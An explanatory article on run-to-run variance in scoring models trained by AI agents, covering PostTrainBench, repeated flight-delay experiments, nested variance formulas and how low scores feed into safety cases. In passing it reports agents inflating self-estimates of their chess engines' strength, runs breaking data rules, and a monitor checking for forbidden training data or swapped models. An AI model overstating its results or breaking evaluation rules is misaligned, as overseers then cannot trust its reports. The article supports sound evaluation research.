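# Run-to-run variance when scoring models trained by AI agents

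## What is scored when an AI agent trains a model?

An AI agent is a language model that works inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools, manages what it reads and controls when it stops. The agent can write code, run it and act on the results. Training a model mostly involves writing and running code, so an agent can also train other models. Researchers have begun to test agents on this by giving them a task and a budget, leaving them to work alone, and scoring the models they deliver.

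The score depends partly on chance. Two attempts by the same agent at the same task, with the same budget, often produce models with very different scores. Run-to-run variance is the spread in scores between such attempts. Anyone who ranks agents by these scores, or cites low scores as evidence that a system they developed lacks a dangerous ability, has to account for it.

### One run from start to finish

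Companies build a chat assistant in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions badly. Post-training then teaches the base model skills such as answering questions, writing code and using tools. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents can do post-training without human help.

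The agent starts with a small base model, a target benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), internet access and a machine with one H100, a graphics processor used for AI in data centres. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. Its task, given in the prompt, is to make the model score as high as possible on the benchmark within ten hours and to leave the best version in a particular folder. One script shows the time remaining, and another lets the agent test its model on the benchmark while it works. The agent may not train on the benchmark's questions or answers, alter the scoring script, or fine-tune or submit any model not derived from the one it received.

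Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one such run. Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with about four billion parameters, for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The agent first tested the original model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for a collection of coding exercises with solutions and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired answers). The agent included a filter in the script to remove any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test.

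The agent's first training job was set to go through 203,178 examples twice, but it hit a time limit after nearly six hours with 38 percent of the work done. The agent saw that it had just under four hours left, cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. This job finished, but the model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent found and downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7 percent on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more, on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3 percent and copied that model into the delivery folder. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model calls. More than half of that time went into the job that never finished, and in a second run the agent might easily choose the smaller data set from the start.

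One agent run covers everything from the prompt to the delivered model. The agent delivers an artifact, which is a trained model in PostTrainBench and the code that trains one in other tests. The evaluators then test the artifact themselves, and the result is the artifact score. In PostTrainBench, a second language model also checks the run's code for forbidden training data or a swapped model. If it finds either, the run counts as if the agent had delivered the base model unchanged.

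Evaluators have good reason not to rely on the score an agent reports. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), agents wrote chess engines and estimated the engines' strength as they went. Most of the estimates were 200 to 1,100 points higher than the researchers' external measurements of the same engines on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for chess players.

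Studies differ in how much access the agent has to the final test. A PostTrainBench agent can run the target benchmark during its ten hours, so it can choose between versions of its model using the same test that will decide its score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used separate data for the agents' own checks and the final score. Its agents improved the training code of a classifier that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could run 40 experiments and check them on 100,000 labelled flights. The researchers then re-ran the delivered code where the agent had no access and scored it on a million other flights that no agent had seen. Under this design, an agent gains little from merely tuning its code to the flights it can see.

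### From 28 models to one number

PostTrainBench uses four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing), medical conversations (HealthBench-Easy) and function calling (BFCL), which means writing correct commands to other software. Each pairing of a base model with a benchmark is a separate task, so a full pass takes 28 agent runs. At ten hours each, those runs cost up to about $840 in processor rental. Rank and colleagues could afford three runs per pairing for the leading agents in their makers' own harnesses, and one for most of the rest.

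To get a single figure for an agent, they first average its results on each benchmark over the four base models. Call that average $s_i$ for benchmark $i$. They then combine the seven averages with weights that depend on how much ordinary post-training improves each benchmark:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad S = \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_i$$

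Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the score of the base models, and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the score of the official versions that the models' developers post-trained and released. On AIME the official versions score 29.2 and the base models 1.7, a gap of 27.5 points. On BFCL the gap is 83.5 points. AIME therefore gets a weight of 0.227 and BFCL a weight of 0.075, so ten extra points raise the total by 2.3 on AIME and by 0.75 on BFCL.

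Under this formula, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points. An agent that left every model unchanged would score 7.5, and one that matched the official versions on every benchmark would score 51.1. The best agent scored 23.2 in March 2026 and 27.9 in the conference version of *PostTrainBench*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that charts these results, reasonably treats the total, which is an average, as a measure of broad competence at post-training. But a safety question is usually narrower, such as whether an agent can produce a model with one particular ability. The relevant evidence for that is the result on one of the 28 pairings, or on a new task built for the purpose. An agent could succeed there and still have a low total.

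### Why the scores enter safety arguments

Before releasing a system, a developer may write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given setting. The simplest kind uses an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are scores or task successes that would count as having the dangerous ability, and presents test results that fall short of them.

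*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard structure. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans either. The developer must show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after being fine-tuned on them, and that such fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do. The developer must also show that the system will keep failing as people modify it after release, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

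Tests of what a language model can do directly can easily miss what it can do by training another model. A language model that sees the carrier, route and departure time of a single flight has little basis for guessing whether the flight will be late, but the same model, running as an agent, can train a classifier on 100,000 past flights. A developer who tests only the guessing learns little about how well the agent could predict delays with a trained classifier. Fine-tuning the system on the proxy task does not measure this ability either, because the evaluators are then changing the system's own weights rather than having it produce a separate model.

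In *Don't Train It, Write It* (late 2026), an agent wrote new components directly into the weights of small language models, without conventional training. One set of components let the models multiply numbers of up to 20 digits exactly, although the agent had run them only on numbers of up to six digits. Another set raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 20 to 41 on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, while a related model with 7 billion parameters scored at most 35.

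*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested agents on writing programs that play computer games. The finished programs make no calls to the language model, so any skill they have is in their own code. On a dungeon game that had never been public, agents that wrote a program in one go won at most 27 percent of held-out games on average. Access to the game during development raised success by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the language model, and the strongest agent's programs won 98 percent. Testing that agent only on programs written in one go would have badly underestimated it.

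A claim of inability therefore has to cover what the system can build, and the proxy tasks should include building it. The claim also needs to state a budget, because almost any competent agent will manage more with a hundred processors and a good private data set than with one processor and ten hours. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position* about abilities that people add to a model later through tools, harnesses or restricted data. They argue that the absolute limit of a model's abilities is increasingly hard to find, and that developers are turning to a question that is easier to answer, namely what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. PostTrainBench tests this for one H100 and ten hours, but not for a well-funded attacker. Even within that budget, a single low score may be bad luck.

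### Mean, standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Four statistical terms are enough to describe that luck. Suppose three agent runs under identical settings produce models that score 20, 25 and 30. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by three, which is 25.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a run from the mean. To get it, square each run's distance from the mean, add the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root:

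$$\sqrt{\frac{(20-25)^2 + (25-25)^2 + (30-25)^2}{3-1}} = 5$$

The run-to-run standard deviation measures how much an agent's results scatter across independent runs under identical settings. Here it is 5, so the variance, which is its square, is 25. More runs make the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate but do not make the scatter itself smaller.

The standard error, by contrast, measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $5/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.9$, so it shrinks as runs are added. Readers often confuse the two, and a "±" after a score may stand for either. In PostTrainBench it stands for one standard deviation across runs.

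A 95 percent confidence interval is a range for the long-run mean, the average score the agent would reach over endless runs, calculated from the standard error. With three runs, the interval is the mean plus or minus 4.30 standard errors, or 12.6 to 37.4 in the example. If evaluators repeated the set of three runs many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the long-run mean. The multiplier is large because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and it falls to about 2 with many runs. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and their scores follow a bell-shaped curve, but three scores are too few to confirm this.

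### Three things people call a seed

Researchers often report results "over three seeds". Strictly, a seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and using the same seed again produces the same sequence of random choices. In work on agents, the word is now used for three different kinds of repetition, which the HumanEval run above can illustrate.

The evaluators could start a new agent run from the same prompt. The agent might find other data, write a different script or avoid the six-hour mistake. They could instead rerun the agent's last script, with its 30,000 examples, using a different training seed. The seed changes such things as the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model. Or they could test the finished model again. A model that samples its answers at random may get different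 problems right the second time, and a fresh set of problems of the same kind would also change the score. This variation is called evaluation noise, and it can be considerable on a short test. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Published work uses "seed" in more than one of these senses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount that the guidance for MLE-bench, a test of agents on 75 data-science competitions, is to use at least three seeds, where "seeds" means agent runs. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times with different training seeds. In the flight-delay experiments, the seed number is only a label that the code never reads, because the language models ran on other companies' servers and the researchers could not fix the models' random choices.

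The sources of chance are nested. Rerunning the agent also repeats the training and evaluation, whereas repeating only the evaluation leaves the agent's choices and the training unchanged. Retraining one agent's recipe five times shows how stable that recipe is, but the error bar from those five scores would be too narrow, perhaps much too narrow, for a claim about the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka quantified these sources for a task where the score is the chance that the classifier ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Rerunning the same delivered code changed that score by about 0.0002, and the limited size of the test set contributed an uncertainty of at least 0.0005. The standard deviation between agent runs was about 0.01.

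## Why do two runs of the same agent give different scores?

An agent run is a long chain of steps, and chance affects most of them. The language model picks its words partly at random. The machine may be slow or short of memory. The training jobs start from random numbers, and the final test has a limited number of questions. Chance differences early in the run can affect the score most, because every later step builds on them.

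### One different token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model uses those probabilities to draw one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

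Even when a language model always picks the most probable token, it can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and to 1 if it subtracts first. A server that runs a language model handles many requests together and may split up the sums differently each time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

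Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between runs. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, with automated tests that check whether the agent has resolved each issue. They combined three language models with two harnesses and two temperatures (0 and the setting each model's developers recommend), and ran each of the twelve combinations on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

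Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler harness, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4 percent at temperature 0. An evaluator who picks temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore test a much weaker agent and still not get them.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, contains a similar comparison. Two of its test conditions were identical until an agent's first attempt had failed, so any difference between the first attempts was due to chance. At temperature 0, one model's first attempt passed in only one of the two conditions on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5 percent. For a second model the figure was 12.7 percent.

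A benchmark average hides most of this variation. In the second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the 500 tasks on an average pass. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent of them at least once but only 15.5 percent every time, so it solved about 37 percent of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Differences in both directions largely cancel when evaluators average over 500 tasks. An agent that trains one model for one benchmark has a single task, so there are no other tasks to average over. Spreads of one or two points on coding leaderboards are therefore a poor guide to the spread of artifact scores.

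### How a small difference grows

Each new token depends on all the text before it, so once two attempts differ in one token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts token by token. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in an attempt that runs to thousands of tokens.

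In one pair of attempts, Qwen3-32B, running at temperature 0, had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and found the right place.

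Most early differences between runs don't affect the result. Nearly nine in ten of the *WatchPoint* tasks had the same result in both runs, although the texts had almost certainly diverged. A difference matters when it leads the agent to take a different action and then build on the result. This can happen at many points when an agent trains a model, such as when it chooses data, sets the size of the first job or decides when to give up on that job. In the HumanEval run that Rank and colleagues logged, one oversized job took up nearly six of the agent's ten hours.

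Scores vary more between runs on some training tasks than on others. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six scientific machine-learning benchmarks. The four runs had similar scores when the gain came from routine engineering, such as starting from a stronger pretrained network, and varied more when it depended on an insight into the scientific problem. Four runs per benchmark is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because an agent can arrive at an obvious improvement in many ways and at an unusual one in only a few.

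Bjarnason and colleagues expect the spread to grow on longer tasks, though they did not measure this. Their harnesses kept the full text of every attempt, but many harnesses for long tasks summarise earlier work to save space. If a summary left out a failed experiment in one run but not in another, that would be another source of difference.

### Memory, time and slow servers

The machine an agent runs on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, at six levels of memory and processing power. With no limits instead of the strictest ones, the share of attempts that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

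As resources rose to about three times the recommended amount, fewer attempts crashed but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agent began to solve tasks using methods that need a lot of memory. For example, on a task that requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, some language models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

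A memory limit that is the same for every run mainly shifts the average score. It can also widen the spread, because an agent that chooses a slightly larger training batch in one run may crash in that run but not in another. Time limits have the same effects, and they particularly penalise slow language models. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* that an attempt lasting ten minutes with a small model can take an hour with a larger one, for the same number of steps. They multiplied the usual time limits by 2 for 8-billion-parameter models and by 16 for 32-billion-parameter models, up to a maximum of two hours.

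Other conditions change between runs. Staff at Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but they did not measure the effect. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) describes a trained model that succeeded in five of five attempts and then, under identical settings, in none of five. The server had been reloading the model before every attempt, and the instability disappeared once the model stayed loaded.

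Runs that start in the same hour on the same machines share these conditions, so they are not fully independent. Their scores may be close together but all too low. Spreading the runs over several days, as Anthropic recommends, reveals such a shared error.

### Training the same recipe again

If evaluators rerun an agent's training script with the same seed, the arithmetic can still differ. The seed fixes the order of the examples, the starting values of new weights, which parts of the network some methods switch off at random, and how other methods alter the examples. But a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel calculations finish, and some software libraries time several algorithms at the start of a run and use the fastest.

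Researchers measured this variance long before agents trained models. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier 16 times with every seed fixed, on the same type of processor, and its accuracy still ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent. Without fixed seeds, the accuracy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits ranged from 8.6 to 99.0 percent, because four of its 16 runs learned almost nothing. Exact repetition is possible on simpler hardware. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small game-playing networks on a laptop CPU, and the same seed reproduced the same weights bit for bit.

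Much of the apparent difference between seeds is luck with the test questions. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the test set. To check whether the high-scoring runs had produced better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Jordan then estimated how much the models would differ on an unlimited supply of images by subtracting from the observed variance the part that would arise if a model's errors on different images were independent. The resulting standard deviation was 0.03 points.

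This result holds for long, stable training. When Jordan stopped after 4 passes through the data rather than 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and 0.52 of that came from real differences in model quality. Fine-tuning BERT-large, an early language model, also produced models of different quality. An agent with ten hours mostly runs short fine-tuning jobs, often with untested settings, so its training is probably closer to these two cases.

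### Testing the same model again

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine models that sample their answers, running each 20 times on mathematics problems. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeats on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40. The upper figures look more like the gap between the best and worst repeats, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either way, the noise is as large as many published improvements. Moving one model between five computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

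Creative writing has no answer key, so evaluators often have a second language model grade it, and that grader also makes errors. Sahu and Pandey had four language models judge whether each of 16 screenshots showed a completed task. Each of the other three agreed with the main grader on at least 14 screenshots. Only two screenshots showed a completed task. One model recognised both, two recognised one each, and the smallest recognised neither.

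A grader can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used an AI grader to check the Greek grammar of several fine-tuned models. A bug had put a stray marker in front of one model's correct answers, and the grader failed them. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss from fine-tuning into a gain. Repeating the grading would not have exposed the bug, because it would have affected every repeat.

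### One formula for all three levels

Evaluators can separate these sources if they repeat each level of the process. They start $n$ agent runs, train $m$ models with the recipe from each run, and test each model $r$ times. Write $y_{ijk}$ for the score on test $k$ of the $j$-th model trained with the recipe from run $i$. Then

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + A_i + T_{ij} + E_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's long-run mean. The agent effect $A_i$ is the amount by which the recipe from run $i$ is better or worse than the agent's average recipe. The training effect $T_{ij}$ is the luck of one training run, and the evaluation effect $E_{ijk}$ is the luck of one test. Each effect averages zero, and their variances are $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If the effects are independent, the mean of all the scores has the variance

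$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nmr}$$

The denominators count how many independent draws of each effect go into the mean. There are $n$ recipes, $nm$ training runs and $nmr$ tests.

An invented example shows how to estimate the three variances. Three agent runs each produce a recipe, and the evaluators train two models with each recipe and test every model twice.

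| Agent run | First model, two tests | Second model, two tests | Mean of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21, 23 | 25, 27 | 24 |
| 2 | 26, 28 | 28, 30 | 28 |
| 3 | 39, 41 | 35, 37 | 38 |

The first step is to estimate $\sigma_E^2$ from the test scores. Each model's two scores are 2 points apart, so their sample variance, and hence the estimate, is 2.

Next, we compare models that share a recipe. In run 1 their means are 22 and 26, which have a variance of 8. Run 2 gives 27 and 29, with a variance of 2, and run 3 gives 40 and 36, with a variance of 8. The average variance is 6. Each mean comes from only two tests, so evaluation noise accounts for 2/2 = 1 of this. The estimate of $\sigma_T^2$ is therefore 6 − 1 = 5.

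The means of the three runs are 24, 28 and 38, and their variance is 52. Each of them averages two models, so luck in training and testing contributes 6/2 = 3. This leaves 49 for $\sigma_A^2$. In general, if $v_E$, $v_T$ and $v_A$ are the three raw variances (here 2, 6 and 52), then

$$\hat\sigma_E^2 = v_E, \qquad \hat\sigma_T^2 = v_T - \frac{v_E}{r}, \qquad \hat\sigma_A^2 = v_A - \frac{v_T}{m}$$

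With little data, a subtraction can give a negative estimate, which researchers usually report as zero. In the example, the agent's choices account for 49 of the total variance of 56. If evaluators trained and tested only once per agent run, the standard deviation between runs would be the square root of 56, about 7.5 points.

Putting the three estimates into the formula gives 49/3 + 5/6 + 2/12 = 17.3, so the standard error of the overall mean is 4.2 points. If the evaluators trained a thousand models with each of the three recipes and tested each model a thousand times, the second and third terms would almost vanish, but the standard error would only fall to 4.0. All the models from run 3 share the same good recipe, so $A_3$ is the same in every one of their scores, and averaging the scores does not shrink it. The evaluators would know precisely how good these three recipes are, but they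 would need new agent runs to learn much more about what the agent will deliver next time.

A common mistake is to treat the twelve scores in the table as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points, less than half the correct value. A simple remedy is to average the scores within each agent run first, then calculate the standard error from the run means. This gives $\sqrt{52/3}$, or 4.2 points, without having to separate the variances.

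The formula leaves out the effects of anything all the runs share, such as the memory limit, a faulty grader or the particular questions on the test. These effects are part of $\mu$, and more runs do not reduce them. Reveron-Fonseca, who tested networks on a fixed set of 64 game maps, adds a term for claims about new maps, equal to the variance in difficulty between maps divided by the number of maps. For one network, this term was so large that no number of training seeds could have brought the margin of error below 5 points.

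Many agents also train several models and deliver the one with the best score. Part of that score comes from luck in training or testing, so a model retrained with the same recipe will tend to score lower. Evaluators who mix delivered and retrained models in one table would mistake this drop for training noise.

### Why the measured shares disagree

Published measurements of the training and evaluation parts support different conclusions. The studies below used training recipes written by people, so their results apply to $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ but not to $\sigma_A^2$.

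Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers retested their models. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a small model to find the right place to click on a screen. Three tests of one model on different processors each gave exactly 278 correct answers out of 510. The questions were the same each time, and the model always took its most probable token. Evaluation noise in this narrow sense was zero. The score still depends on which 510 questions were chosen, however, and when researchers compare seeds, that effect counts as training noise, as in Jordan's image classifiers.

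Raoof and colleagues used sampling when they tested their models on tasks with many steps, and found a lot of evaluation noise. They trained an agent model three times, with slightly different settings, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The three models' averages over the two main benchmarks were within 1.6 points of each other. When they tested one of the models twice, its score changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most individual benchmarks, and by about 11 points on a finance test with 50 tasks. They conclude that most of the variation on individual benchmarks comes from the small number of tasks. This is a rough estimate, because there were only three training runs and their settings differed. The three models also came from before training collapsed and the average reward fell from 0.51 to about 0.13. An agent that continued training could have delivered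 a far worse model.

The stability of the training matters just as much. In *WinDOM*, three seeds differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, also with three seeds and without sampling at test time, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They put the training variation at roughly twice their benchmark's sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points. This comparison is loose because it compares the full range of three scores with a margin of error, and almost all of that range comes from the run that scored 68.7. In that run, the model left out the required answer line on 41 percent of the questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two, so part of the drop in score came from not following the format. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but with only three runs,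 its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Sahu and Pandey examined more runs and found that bad ones can form a separate cluster. They fine-tuned a model that operates websites so that it would correct particular mistakes. In the hardest case, the model had to click a filter on a copy of a job site. Five seeds gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, and the average, 0.53, is far from all five. With ten seeds, the rates clustered around 0.09 and 0.80, though a statistical test for two peaks gave only moderate evidence (p = 0.07). In an earlier draft, they had reported no successes in 14 tests and concluded that training could not teach the model this click. They withdrew that claim after repeating the training.

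They crossed three independently collected batches of training data with eight seeds, and in each of three cases the seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance. In the hardest case, the data batch explained 48 percent, and about another third was a remainder that neither the batch nor the seed explained alone. Part of that remainder comes from processors that do not repeat their calculations exactly, and part may come from seeds that suit one batch but not another. Retraining can therefore give a noticeably different model even though the seed explains little of the variance. In the nested formula, the seed and most of the remainder belong to $\sigma_T^2$. The data batch belongs to $\sigma_A^2$ when each agent run collects its own data, as in PostTrainBench. An evaluator who only retrains an agent's recipe on its saved data will then miss the variation between data batches, which was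 the largest source in this case.

The shares also depend on the kind of score. Reveron-Fonseca trained two types of small network to find a red ball in a maze, with 30 seeds each, and tested every saved version three more times. Evaluation noise made up 16 percent of the variance between seeds in success rate for one type and 37 percent for the other. The study also judged whether each network had acquired the task, which required a success rate of about 75 percent in two consecutive tests. Evaluation noise made up 76 percent of the variance in this yes-or-no verdict. New tests of the same saved versions reversed the verdict for 8 of the 30 networks of the better type, because many were so close to the threshold that lucky successes in one or two mazes were enough to pass it. A developer who reduces an artifact score to "above" or "below" a capability threshold faces the same problem whenever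 the score is near the threshold.

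## How large is the variation in the tests run so far?

Measuring how much an agent's results vary requires new runs of the agent. These are expensive, so few researchers have done many. The largest collection, from September 2026, has 52 runs per agent. The other tests below have three or four.

### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

In their flight-delay experiments, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran agents 584 times on one task. They first surveyed six harnesses and six hosted language models, with three runs per combination. They then paired three of the harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two of the language models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each pairing 52 times, with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine. Finally, they ran each of the three harnesses 52 times with GLM-5.3, a larger model.

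The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an agent's classifier ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The agents started from working code whose classifier scored 0.7148.

| Harness and language model | Mean AUC | Run-to-run standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
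| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

These figures leave out the ten of 312 runs that broke the task's rules on data. The six means span 0.0095, which is less than the median run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107. Based on the figures in the table, the choice of pairing accounts for only about 9 percent of the variance between single runs, and the rest is variation between runs of the same pairing.

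The spread is also large compared with the agents' average improvement in AUC, which was about 0.028. One standard deviation is nearly 40 percent of that gain. Every run of the six pairings that followed the rules beat the starting code, by margins ranging from 0.0007 to 0.0547. One run was enough to show that these agents could improve the classifier, but it gave a poor estimate of how much.

Retraining a delivered program barely changes its score, so almost all of the spread comes from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote. Part of that difference may come from how much computing the agents chose to do. Each run had a budget of five hours of processor time, and within a pairing the runs that used more of it tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly). All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the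 budget still carried out their full 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computing. The correlation doesn't prove that more computing would have helped them, because an agent whose search is going well may also decide to use more.

Changes in the hosted language-model services during the experiments may also have added to the spread. Anyone who uses the same services will face the same changes, so it makes sense to include their effect.

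### Three runs often favour the wrong agent

Many evaluators run each agent three times and compare the averages. To see how often this misleads, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every possible set from another pairing that used the same language model. The pairing with the lower overall mean had the higher three-run average in 28 to 44 percent of the comparisons, depending on the pairings.

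A standard formula gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the long-run means of two agents differ by $d$, their run-to-run standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each runs $n$ times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}$, and the probability that the weaker agent comes out ahead is roughly

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}}\right)$$

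where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below $x$. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi leads OpenCode by 0.0053. The standard error for three runs each is 0.0091, so the lead is 0.58 standard errors and the probability of the wrong order is 28 percent. Between pi and Hermes the lead is only 0.0015, and the probability rises to 44 percent, close to a coin toss. For that pair, even 52 runs each do not establish which is better, because the standard error of the difference is still 0.0023.

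The initial survey had only three runs per harness. On four of the six language models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 1.0 to 1.3 times the gap between the best and worst run of a typical harness. Six equally good harnesses would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance. On the other two models, the ratio was higher because one harness had used little of its computing budget.

A difference that is clear on average can be hard to see in single runs. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the mean AUC by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but a team that ran each model once would still have picked the smaller one 28 percent of the time.

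The agents had tuned their code on flights from 2006, and the main test used flights from the same year. On a million flights from 2007, the median run-to-run standard deviation fell from 0.0107 to 0.0060. The average gain over the starting code fell proportionally more, from 0.0280 to 0.0092, as did the spread between the six pairing means, from 0.0095 to 0.0021. The run-to-run standard deviation was therefore nearly three times as large as the spread between pairings. Of the 446 rule-abiding programs from the two larger experiments, 33 now scored below the starting code. Runs' ranks within their pairings had a correlation of only 0.38 between the two years, so much of what made one run better than another in 2006 was specific to that year.

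These results all come from one task with tabular data and mostly small, cheap language models. The amount of variation may differ for other tasks or models, but no other test of trained models has nearly as many repeats.

### Three passes through PostTrainBench

In March 2026, Rank and colleagues ran ten agents three times each on all 28 PostTrainBench tasks, and the best agent scored 23.2 points. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported much higher scores: 39.0 for the system of several cooperating agents it introduced, 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, and 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The March results are more useful here because they include the spread between repeated runs.

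The standard deviations of the ten totals range from 0.8 points, for GPT-5.3 Codex at medium reasoning effort, to 4.5 points, for Claude Opus 4.5. Each is a very rough estimate because it comes from only three passes. Averaging the ten variances and taking the square root gives 2.5 points. If every agent had a true standard deviation of 2.5 points, the smallest and largest of ten such estimates would typically be about 0.8 and 4.3, close to the reported extremes. There is therefore no reason in these data to think that some agents vary more than others, and 2.5 points is a better guess for any one agent than the estimate from its own three passes.

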